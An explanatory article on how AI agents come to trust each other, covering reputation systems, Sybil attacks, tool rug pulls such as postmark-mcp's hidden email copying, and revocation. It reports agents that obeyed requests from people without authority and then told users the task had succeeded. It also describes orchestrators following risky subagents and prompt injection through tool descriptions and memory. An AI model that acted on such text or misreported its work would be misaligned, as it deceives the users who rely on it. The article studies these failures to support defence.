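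A newer test suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away, although its set-up was different. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models received messages from someone who had no authority over their task but asked them to change it. The agents followed the instruction in 46.2% of the runs in which it reached them, compared with 19.5% for text injected into records. About half of the agents that read such a message acted on it and told the user that the task had succeeded. Developers have worked hard to make models wary of hidden instructions, but a plain request from someone without authority may not trigger the same caution.

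Rank also matters. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests from a higher-status agent. The dataset of requests includes prompts as mild as asking for a dirty joke, so the result is weak evidence about serious harm.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, which assign work to other agents and decide what to do with the results, rather than agents that take orders, as in the tests above. Each orchestrator had four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on it in an average of 72.0% of cases across 16 systems, with a range of 48% to 100%. When the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0%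 of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The orchestrators also relied on labels showing whether a subagent belonged to their own family of models. Swapping these labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky answer. Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the labels helped most consistently. A language model scored the runs, and it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96. If the travel company's agent chooses its suppliers this way, the assistant should give that agent's recommendations little weight.

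In experiments with language models, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found that a single persuasive agent could take over the outcome of a group discussion. Their paper, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, models each agent's next opinion as a weighted average of its starting view, its current view and its neighbours' views. An attacker that never changes its view keeps pulling the others towards that view. Making every agent more stubborn protects the group but makes it harder for the agents to agree. Their preferred defence lowers the weight of suspect agents as the discussion goes on.

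### When checking costs a coin

Agents can also be too suspicious. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), four agents play a survival game in which they must assemble a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

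Three of the agents run the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen can decide when it gives wrong answers. The others never see D fail and have to infer its failures from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death. Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks than the same model does without memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
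|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut them less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. The counts include checks on every teammate, so part of the drop may come from confidence in the team's routine rather than trust in D.

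After D failed once in the first game, most of the models that had learned to trust checked more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as often as a model with no memory, while Sonnet checked as often on average as if D had never failed. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at D, whereas the two Claude models kept checking everyone.

Sonnet checked D more often after two failures in a row than after two failures spread out. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. An even split between the four puzzles would be 25%. An agent that only counted failures would treat the two cases alike, or be slightly warier in the second because the last failure was more recent. Chen suggests that models compress a partner's record into a story, and that two failures together make a clearer one.

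Constant checking did badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in all six scenarios, and 99% of its agents' deaths happened in rounds when nobody volunteered. In the scenarios where D failed, Gemini's agents survived 43.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1, which had the highest score in every scenario. Chen concludes that regulators should not require agents to check each other as much as possible.

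That conclusion is reasonable where delay does serious harm, but the game can't show that it holds more generally. Indecision is fatal in the game, whereas a hotel booking can usually wait another minute for a check. Flash may also have played badly for other reasons, and D made mistakes but never tried to deceive anyone.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested newer models on 324 scenarios where the best decision can be calculated exactly. A check is worth buying only if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its price, so a check that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however informative. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

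Each scenario involved three decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three right in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5 to 81.5%. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all models, 61 of 108 unnecessary checks could not have reduced later costs. Telling the models the exact probabilities corrected some mistakes but introduced others.

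Models therefore tend to check too much when a prompt states prices and odds, and too little when a request comes as ordinary work. A general instruction to be more or less careful would make one of these problems worse.

### Reputation and the web of trust

An agent with no trusted recommender can look at the experiences many others have had with a candidate. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public record of an agent's past conduct, from trust, the private threshold a relying party sets for a particular job. The same record might be good enough for booking a €90 room but not a conference for 200 people.

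A web of trust builds such a record from individual endorsements without a central authority. In the best-known example, users of the encryption program PGP sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. For agents, Tomašev and colleagues imagine replacing a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for specific skills, such as translating legal documents.

Trust weakens along a chain of endorsements because the confidence in each link is multiplied, and the product of many numbers below 1 shrinks toward zero. *Trust transitivity in social networks* found that in large random networks the average trust between two members vanishes unless a certain share of the links carry complete confidence. Strangers who are each only fairly sure of a few others therefore can't support trust across the whole network, and somebody has to decide which links to trust completely.

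EigenTrust turns individual ratings into one score per participant. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. Each participant i divides its trust among the others according to how well past dealings went, so that its shares cᵢⱼ add up to 1. The score of participant j is the sum of the shares it receives, each weighted by the score of the participant that gives it:

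tⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ, or for all participants at once, t = Cᵀt

The definition is circular, but a computer can start with equal scores and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. Suppose A divides its trust equally between B and C, B gives all its trust to C, and C gives all its trust to A. The scores settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C.

A group of cheats could rate only one another and keep whatever trust flows in. EigenTrust counters this by returning a fraction a of the total trust to a few participants known to be honest, described by p:

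t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Those participants are a small allowlist, and the method depends on whoever chose them. The scores are also relative, so the highest-rated agent in a bad market may still be bad. EigenTrust merges functional and referral trust, so an agent that does good work gains more influence over other agents' scores. A competent booking agent could use that influence to promote a dishonest partner.

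### Fake reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one person creates many identities that appear unrelated and uses them to praise one agent or discredit its rivals. ERC-8004, a set of registries for AI agents on public blockchains, went into service in January 2026 and has since been a live test of how well an open system resists such attacks. Its identity registry gives each agent a permanent number, and its reputation registry stores ratings that anyone can read.

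Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
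| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. At the median price, 1,000 fake ratings on Base cost $2.70. Most attackers would need far fewer, because a single top rating lifts the median rated agent above a threshold of 90 on all three blockchains, according to *AgentValve* (2026). More than 98% of the ratings contain no proof of payment or link to a task, so a relying party can't tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent.

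Flagging relies on judging patterns of behaviour, so some flagged reviewers may be honest. Even so, an agent that consulted these scores in May would mostly have seen ratings from people who rate agents in bulk. Requiring proof of payment with each rating would make bulk rating more expensive, but an owner could pay its own agent and lose only the transaction fee.

*AgentValve* aims to limit the damage fake agents can do instead of identifying them. Each participant states how much trust it will extend to each partner, and the total that reaches a group can't exceed what outsiders have extended to it. If honest agents have extended a total of €500 to an attacker's identities, the attacker can't get past €500 by creating more identities. This protects honest agents only if they are careful about the connections they make, so they still have to judge strangers.

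### Nine in ten, or 900 in 1,000?

Honest ratings can mislead as well, because a percentage hides how much evidence there is. Nine successes in 10 jobs and 900 in 1,000 are both 90%, but the first agent may simply have been lucky. The Wilson lower bound adjusts for this. With a success rate p̂ over n jobs and z = 1.96, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate.

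| Record | Raw success rate | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% |

A relying party that ranks agents by the lower bound will prefer the agent with 100 failures to the one with a perfect record over 10 jobs. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses the bound for high-stakes decisions about which of two agents to believe. Each agent has a separate record for each field, so one with a long history in coding starts with no record in medicine.

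The system gives newcomers a neutral raw score of 0.5. This helps honest newcomers, but it also lets an agent with a score of 0.3 raise it to 0.5 by registering again under a new identity, a trick known as whitewashing. Starting everyone at zero would prevent this but make it harder for a good new agent to find its first customer.

The bound also holds only if the recorded jobs resemble the next one. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Suppose a booking agent succeeds with 99% of single-room bookings and 70% of group bookings, and 95% of its jobs are single rooms. Its overall success rate is 97.6%, which overstates its reliability for a customer with a group of 40. Separate records for each type of job would fix this, but each record would have fewer cases, so its bound would be lower.

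A dishonest agent can deliberately complete hundreds of small jobs properly and then cheat on a large one. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls this "reputation milking". No statistic computed from the small jobs will reveal it, because the agent did them well. The relying party can only limit how much any one job puts at risk.

### Six grounds for trust compared

Hu and Rong sort the ways agents can come to trust each other into six models. Most correspond to mechanisms such as certificates, remote attestation and limited permissions. The last column of the table applies these models to a chain in which one agent hires another.

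| Model | What the relying party depends on | Main weakness | What carries over to a hired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it | Nothing |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | A careless issuer, or a credential that is out of date | Nothing, unless the hired agent has its own |
| Proof | Signatures, remote attestation or zero-knowledge proofs | High cost, and a harmful program can also run correctly | Nothing, unless the hired agent supplies its own |
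| Stake | Money the agent loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect and prove the misbehaviour | The hirer's deposit, if it covers subcontractors |
| Reputation | Ratings and past results | Fake identities, collusion and slow reaction | A recommendation, worth as much as the hirer's judgement |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Lost usefulness, and ways around the limits | The same limits or tighter ones |

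Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough. They would let agents rely on self-descriptions and credentials for harmless work, such as reading public data, and require proofs and deposits before anything with serious consequences. In their view, reputation could influence which agent gets considered first or how often someone audits it, but should never replace those safeguards. Their November 2025 comparison is conceptual and includes no experiments. The ERC-8004 data have since supported their caution about reputation.

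Deposits are the least familiar of the six. An agent, or the company behind it, puts money in the hands of a third party and forfeits it for breaking the rules. If cheating brings in g and the chance of getting caught is q, the deposit s deters a purely selfish agent only when

qs > g

For a gain of €400 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the deposit has to be more than €1,600, four times the price of the room. Requirements like this favour large companies, and they don't stop an attacker who wants to cause damage and is willing to lose the deposit.

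Unlike a good record, a deposit can be extended to cover agents further down the chain. If the travel company agrees that its deposit also covers the hotel's agent, the employer can recover its money after a failed booking without knowing anything about that agent, although the employee would still have no room in Lisbon. The agreement also gives the travel company a financial reason to choose its hotels well.

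## What happens to trust when a model, prompt or tool is updated?

Suppose the travel company tested the hotel's agent in March and added it to its allowlist. In June an agent still answers at the same address with a valid certificate, but the hotel has since switched to a newer model, rewritten the agent's instructions and replaced its payment tool. The allowlist entry covers only the agent's name, but its behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, which several other parties can change. Otsuka and colleagues similarly argue that credentials authenticate the "container" (a token or a certificate) and not the model and prompt inside it.

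### Who can change an agent, and who would notice?

| Part | Who can change it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's provider, or the hotel by choosing another model | The hotel, if the model's name changes too |
| Provider's hidden settings, such as how long the model reasons | The provider | Often nobody outside the provider |
| System prompt | The hotel | The hotel |
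| Tools | Their publishers, at any time if the tool runs on a remote server | A user who compares definitions, but not if only the code behind them changes |
| Skills | Their publishers, and whoever controls any web address they read from | A user who hashes the files, but not if only the fetched text changes |
| Memory | The agent itself, and outsiders whose text it stores | Usually nobody, until it affects a later job |

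The travel company sees only the messages that the hotel's agent sends, so it would probably learn of a change from a booking that went wrong. Even the hotel can't monitor everything that affects its agent's behaviour. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term memory as a "persistent and delayed attack surface". A guest's message that the agent stores in May could alter a booking in July, even if the model, prompt and tools stay the same.

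### How long does an approval stay accurate?

If a part changes at random, r times a month on average, the chance that it has not changed after t months is e^(−rt). For an agent with k such parts, the chance that nothing has changed is

P = e^(−krt)

If an agent has five parts that each change once a month on average, the chance that none has changed is 31% after a week and 0.7% after a month. Half of such agents would change within about four days.

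The formula assumes that the parts change independently and at a steady rate. But an operator often replaces the model, prompt and tools in a single release, which leaves longer periods without change than the formula predicts. The parts also change at different rates, so kr must be replaced by the sum of their rates. The formula also counts every change, including a corrected spelling mistake.

Measured rates of change vary widely. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed fixed versions of 16 published MCP servers and repeatedly sent them the same test requests over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools changed their responses. At that rate, an agent with five such tools would have a 53% chance of seeing no change in that time, so the example of one change a month is far too pessimistic for tools with fixed versions. Tools change more when their versions are not fixed. *MCPEvol-Bench*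 (2026) found that 32.5% of servers' original tools had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1% had been withdrawn.

Changes also tend to come soon after publication. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied the history of every server in the official MCP Registry and found that, among servers that ever changed their registry entries, the median time to the first change was zero days. A reviewer who approves a tool on the day it is published may therefore be approving a version that is replaced later that day.

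### What updates do to behaviour

In the best-known early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks (summarised in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have also changed while keeping the same name.

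*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of GPT-5, both run under the same model name in OpenAI's API. Both used 14 prompts from a benchmark of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking. In August 2025, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, which could explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times. GPT-5's results improved between the tests, so an outdated evaluation can underrate a model as well as overrate it.

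According to Kaplan, OpenAI can point that name at a newer version whenever it likes. A name that includes a date should be more stable. Yet *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect measured on the dated model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked the protocol and the model's name, and consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. An exact zero in every run could also come from a fault in the test, so this single case is weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model.

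Even an update that improves a model overall can break tasks that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. The newer versions were all more accurate on average, but on one set of programming problems, the newer version in each of the five main updates failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older one had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. A hotel therefore could not tell from an average score whether an update had broken its own bookings.

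Some regressions affect the form of an answer, which matters when another program has to read it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of Claude models in which Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause, but a model's output varies from run to run, so one failure could easily be chance.

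Kaplan's own experiments show how a hidden setting can conceal a change in a model's weights. He further trained two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator that shortens the model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that earlier tests missed. Kaplan induced the change deliberately and in small models, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause hidden problems like this.

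### One line in version 1.0.16

In September 2025 a package called postmark-mcp appeared on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. It let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. Up to version 1.0.15 it worked as advertised. According to the security firm Koi, in version 1.0.16 its author added a single line of code that put a hidden recipient on every message, sending copies of users' password resets, invoices and internal memos to a server he controlled. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

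The agent asked the tool to send an email and the tool reported success, so the agent had no sign of a problem. This kind of attack, in which a publisher earns acceptance and then ships something harmful, is called a rug pull.

Postmark's *Security Alert* says the company had nothing to do with the package that impersonated it. Koi says the author copied the code from Postmark's official repository. A check on who published the package could therefore have blocked every version, including the harmless ones.

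The security firm Snyk dates the package's first release to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so its good record lasted two days at most. Accounts of the case tend to exaggerate how much trust it had earned. Koi, for example, describes it as part of developers' daily work. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess based on 1,500 weekly downloads and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. The package was no longer on npm by 25 September.

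### When the description changes after approval

Publishers can also change a tool's description. A model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so a new sentence there can work as an instruction. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, lists a swapped description as a form of rug pull, along with a redirected web address, a back door in the code and a compromised dependency (other software that the tool relies on).

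Outsiders would struggle to see many of these changes. The official registry doesn't record tools' definitions, so rewriting one leaves no trace there. Kraishan examined the fields it does record for 8,900 servers with more than one version. About 40.6% had changed silently at least once, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Most of these had only reworded the server's description, but 370 had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, though neither the registry nor a user's software could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

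Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding, probably because careless developers both make silent changes and leave security flaws. Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious tool descriptions. The scan searched for known patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions, but openly malicious descriptions appear to be rare in the registry.

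An update can also change the inputs a tool accepts. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run commands on a computer, the agent could supply a command and a time limit. In the next version, it could also choose which program interprets the command. Old requests still worked, but a user's earlier approval of the tool now covered more than before.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined how eight products for connecting or scanning MCP tools handle such a change. The study could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those six asked the user to approve the tool again. VS Code, for example, ties an approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval remains valid after the change. Web browsers handle this better, since they disable an extension when an update requires a new permission.

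### Eight responses to one bad update

The postmark-mcp case allows a rough comparison of the ways to keep an approval current.

| Response | Would it have kept out version 1.0.16? |
|---|---|
| Stay on one exact version or hash | Yes, for anyone who had fixed an earlier version |
| Wait ten days before installing an update | Yes, because the package had gone from npm by then |
| Ask for approval again when the description or inputs change | Probably not, since Koi reports only one new line of code |
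| Re-test the tool's responses | Only if the tester also inspected the outgoing email |
| Let approvals expire after 30 days | No, because the package turned malicious within two days |
| Let trust scores decay with time | No, for the same reason |
| Publish a log of changes | Only if somebody read the new line |
| Rely on notice from the publisher | No, because the publisher was the attacker |

One case can't settle which response is best. It favours fixed versions, and other cases favour quick updates.

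### Pin or update?

Keeping a fixed version, known as pinning, also preserves that version's flaws. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two releases of a reference MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. A specially written request made the November 2025 release create a file it should not have, while the December release rejected the same request. Both releases showed the agent the same relevant description, so a user who had pinned the November version would have seen no sign of the problem.

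A user who updates automatically would have received the Git fix at once, but also the postmark-mcp back door. A short delay is a reasonable compromise for ordinary updates. Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious and other people discover half of those within ten days. Waiting ten days then avoids a risk of one in 2,000. If a malicious update and an attack on the old version would do equal harm, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of someone exploiting the old version in those ten days is below one in 2,000. This is plausible for an update that adds a feature, but not for one that fixes a flaw attackers are already using. The delay also helps only if somebody else installs the update first and notices the problem.

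Reviewers can also save time by reading only what has changed. Koi found the new line in postmark-mcp after its software flagged unusual behaviour in the new version, but a person comparing the two versions could have seen it in a minute. Larger updates take longer to review, and reviewers can't check a model's weights this way.

Pinning a version may fix less than the user thinks. All seven tools that changed in the *ProbeID* test had fixed version numbers, and three changed after the same versions were reinstalled. Possible causes include newer dependencies and changes to an online service behind the tool. Customers of a closed model can't pin a hash, so they have to trust the provider not to change the model behind a dated name.

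Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model for the 10% of requests most likely to go wrong under the new one. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points for one pair of Google's Gemma models on a set of programming problems. In two other cases they describe, it brought no clear gain because it also replaced good new answers with worse old ones.

### A different hash, but does it matter?

Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include hashes of the model and software version in an agent's identity, so that any modification invalidates the identity. This would stop an updated agent from keeping an approval given to its earlier version. But a harmless correction changes the hash just as a back door does, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters. An honest agent could lose its certificates and track record with every bug fix, which would give its owner a reason to postpone fixes.

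Ameur and colleagues measured how often different rules would require a new approval from the user. They compared successive versions of tools in 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026.

| Ask again when | New approvals | What passes without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | New code behind the same definition |
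| The permitted inputs change | 1,197 | That, and new descriptions |
| The inputs may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | All of that, and changes that only restrict the inputs |
| Old requests might stop working | 617 | New code, new descriptions, and 412 changes that allow something new |

The strictest rule would have prompted users an average of about 51 times per server. After that many prompts, many users would be approving without reading, as Anthropic's testers did. SchemaCaps cuts the number of prompts by 68% and still stops every update that visibly widens what the agent can request. For instance, it prompted users about the new setting in Desktop Commander, which the last rule let through.

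Users still get questions from SchemaCaps about many unimportant changes. Of the 580 updates that kept old requests working, 412 allowed something new, but the researchers judged that at least 76 gave the agent a new or wider choice over what it acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. They did not study how many of the questions users would find unnecessary. SchemaCaps also ignores descriptions, the part of a definition where instructions are easiest to hide. A company could have software or a person review new descriptions separately, although that would bring back some of the work SchemaCaps saves.

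None of these four rules detects new code behind an unchanged definition. If the user can't hash the code and the server offers no remote attestation, they can only test what the tool does.

### Testing again

*ProbeID* is a method for such tests. When a company approves a tool, it records the tool's responses to a set of test requests. Later it sends a secret, random selection of those requests and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. In one test with eight altered tools, checks of 32 requests wrongly accepted the altered version 0.6% of the time. Two other altered tools passed every check because none of the recorded requests used the part that had changed.

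Changes that affect few requests are the most likely to be missed. If a change affects one request in 1,000, a check of 32 requests has about a 3% chance of finding it. *ProbeID* also can't detect a side effect that leaves the response unchanged, such as a hidden recipient on an email. Even so, in an experiment with an agent, it reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9.

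An agent or model is harder to re-test than a tool because it may answer the same request differently each time. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic, the proportion of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

The outcomes might be booking a room, refusing, or asking a person. Suppose the hotel runs 200 past requests through its updated agent and 12 have a different outcome, so D is 6%. The update didn't necessarily cause the difference. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, two runs of the same version gave different results in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another. Kaplan recommends first comparing two runs of the unchanged model to find out how much of the difference is noise.

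D also doesn't measure changes within an outcome. An agent that still books a room for every request, but now chooses non-refundable rooms, has a D of zero. The hotel would also have to check the details of the bookings.

### Expiry dates and fading scores

Re-testing on change works only if the relying party learns of the change. An expiry date forces a new look even when nobody has announced anything. The survival formula gives a way to choose the date. To keep the chance that nothing has changed at P or higher, the approval should last no longer than

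t = −ln(P) / (kr)

With five parts that each change monthly and P at 90%, that is about 15 hours. If only one change in 50 affects anything the relying party cares about, it is about a month. At these rates, the chance that no important change happens between AIUC-1's quarterly tests is 74%, and the chance that nothing changes at all is less than one in a million. The result depends heavily on the share of changes that matter, which nobody has measured well.

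A trust score can decline gradually instead of expiring on a fixed day. In the system built by Jlassi and colleagues, an agent's score moves towards a neutral 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days:

new score = 0.5 + (old score − 0.5) × 2^(−days/30)

If an agent with a score of 0.9 does no recorded work, its score falls to 0.7 after 30 days and 0.6 after 60. This is sensible for an inactive agent, but the score depends on time and not on whether the agent has changed. If its model were completely replaced, the agent would still have a score of 0.88 two days later. The rule also helps bad agents, since a score of 0.2 rises to 0.35 after a month without work. A relying party could correct both faults by lowering a good score whenever it learns of an update and letting a poor score recover only through good work.

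### Logs and notices

No one can act on a change unless someone reports it. Kraishan recommends that the MCP Registry record every version of a tool's definition, publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form, and require users' consent when a server moves to another host. Until the registry does this, users' software could save the host and package hash from the first connection and warn users if either changes.

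A public log could also expose a dishonest server that shows reviewers a harmless definition and a chosen victim a different one. If every user's software compared the definition it received with the same log, the victim's software would find the mismatch. The log would still not show what code runs behind an unchanged definition.

Model providers can help by keeping dated versions available and giving notice before retiring them, so that customers have time to test the replacement. Notice is most useful for planned releases by honest companies. It doesn't cover changes that a provider considers too small to mention, and the travel company could act on it only if the hotel passed it on.

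### Between the check and the use

Even an accurate check describes only the moment at which it took place. Security engineers call the period that follows the gap between time of check and time of use. Kim and Kang show how an ordinary update can fall into it, with two genuine releases of GitHub's MCP server:

1. An agent connects to version 1.4, which makes a new code repository private unless the request specifies otherwise. The agent wants a private repository, so it sends only a name.
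2. While the request waits for approval, the operator goes back to version 1.3.
3. Version 1.3 receives the same request and makes the repository public, because that is its default.

The person who approved the request read the right text, both releases are authentic, and the request is valid in both. Kim and Kang recorded the effects locally instead of publishing anyone's code. In a similar test with an invented tool and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, all 12 requests that were waiting during an update produced the new version's effect.

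Pinning a request to the exact version the agent saw prevents this, but it also blocks harmless requests once that version is replaced. Kim and Kang built a system that works out what each waiting request would do under the new version before it runs. They tried it on six requests, three of which would have created public repositories by mistake. It blocked those three and completed the others. Exact pinning blocked all six, and blanket approval of the new version let all six through. Their system needs a trusted gateway and reviewed descriptions of each tool's effects, so a small company is unlikely to build one soon.

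An easier precaution is to state every important requirement in the request instead of relying on defaults. When the agent's request said that the repository should be private, both versions made it private. For the Lisbon trip, the travel company's agent could explicitly ask for a cancellable room, in case the hotel changes its standard terms while the employee is deciding whether to approve the booking.

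## How is trust withdrawn after a compromise?

Suppose an attacker copies the signing key of the hotel's agent in the middle of the Lisbon booking. The agent's certificate expires in 60 days, and until then the attacker's signatures will pass every check unless somebody notices the theft and gets everyone who relies on the key to stop accepting it. Withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires is called revocation.

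### Stolen keys, corrupted issuers and hijacked agents

Someone who steals an agent's key or token can impersonate it from anywhere. A corrupted certifier can vouch for any number of false agents, and a corrupted publisher can make an accepted tool harmful through an update. An attacker can also hijack an agent through prompt injection without stealing anything, and the agent keeps its own key, software and permissions.

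| Check | Stolen key or token | Corrupted publisher or certifier | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificate | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Token tied to a private key | Stops a stolen token, unless the thief has the key too | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hash of approved files | Misses it | Catches changed files, but not false certificates | Misses it |
| Public log of certificates | Misses it | Exposes false certificates, if the real owner reads the log | Misses it |
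| Remote attestation | Catches a thief who uses different software | Helps only if the reference value comes from somebody else | Misses it |
| Monitoring of actions | May notice unusual requests | May notice harmful behaviour | May notice harmful behaviour |

Someone who steals a key may also try to shift the blame by forging or shortening the delegation chain. Liu and Yu point out that such a chain can name the wrong company as responsible and so obstruct revocation. Investigators would then cancel an innocent company's credentials while the thief kept using the key.

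The best-known case of a compromised certifier is DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates. An attacker broke in and, on 10 July 2011, issued a certificate for Google's domains, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. The certificate's signature, name and dates were all valid. Google's Chrome browser rejected it only because it had a built-in list of the issuers that Google used. An Iranian user reported the browser's warning in late August.

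DigiNotar revoked the attacker's certificate on 29 August, 50 days after it was issued. Nobody could be sure which other certificates the attacker had created, so browser makers stopped accepting any certificate from DigiNotar. Its honest customers, including Dutch government sites, had to find another issuer. The main browsers now require issuers to enter certificates in public logs, where domain owners can find any they didn't request.

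Prompt injection is harder to notice, especially if the planted text lies unused in an agent's memory for weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, so there is little evidence on how long such an attack would go unnoticed.

Revoking a hijacked agent's credentials stops it but doesn't repair it. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, requires an agent to authenticate again before it gets a new credential. A hijacked agent would pass this check because its identity hasn't changed. Its operator first has to remove the attacker's instructions from its memory, or the new credential will go to an agent that is still following them.

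### Four ways to spread the news

Web browsers have dealt with revoked certificates since the 1990s. In the oldest method, the issuer signs a list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Relying parties download the list at intervals and reject anything on it. They can keep using their last copy if the issuer is offline, and the issuer doesn't learn whom they are dealing with. But a relying party that downloads the list once a day can be a day late in learning of a revocation, and the list can grow very long. In April 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many web servers. When Cloudflare replaced its customers' certificates, the list kept by its issuer, GlobalSign, grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes. Firefox now avoids this by compressing the revocations of all public issuers into a small file that it updates several times a day.

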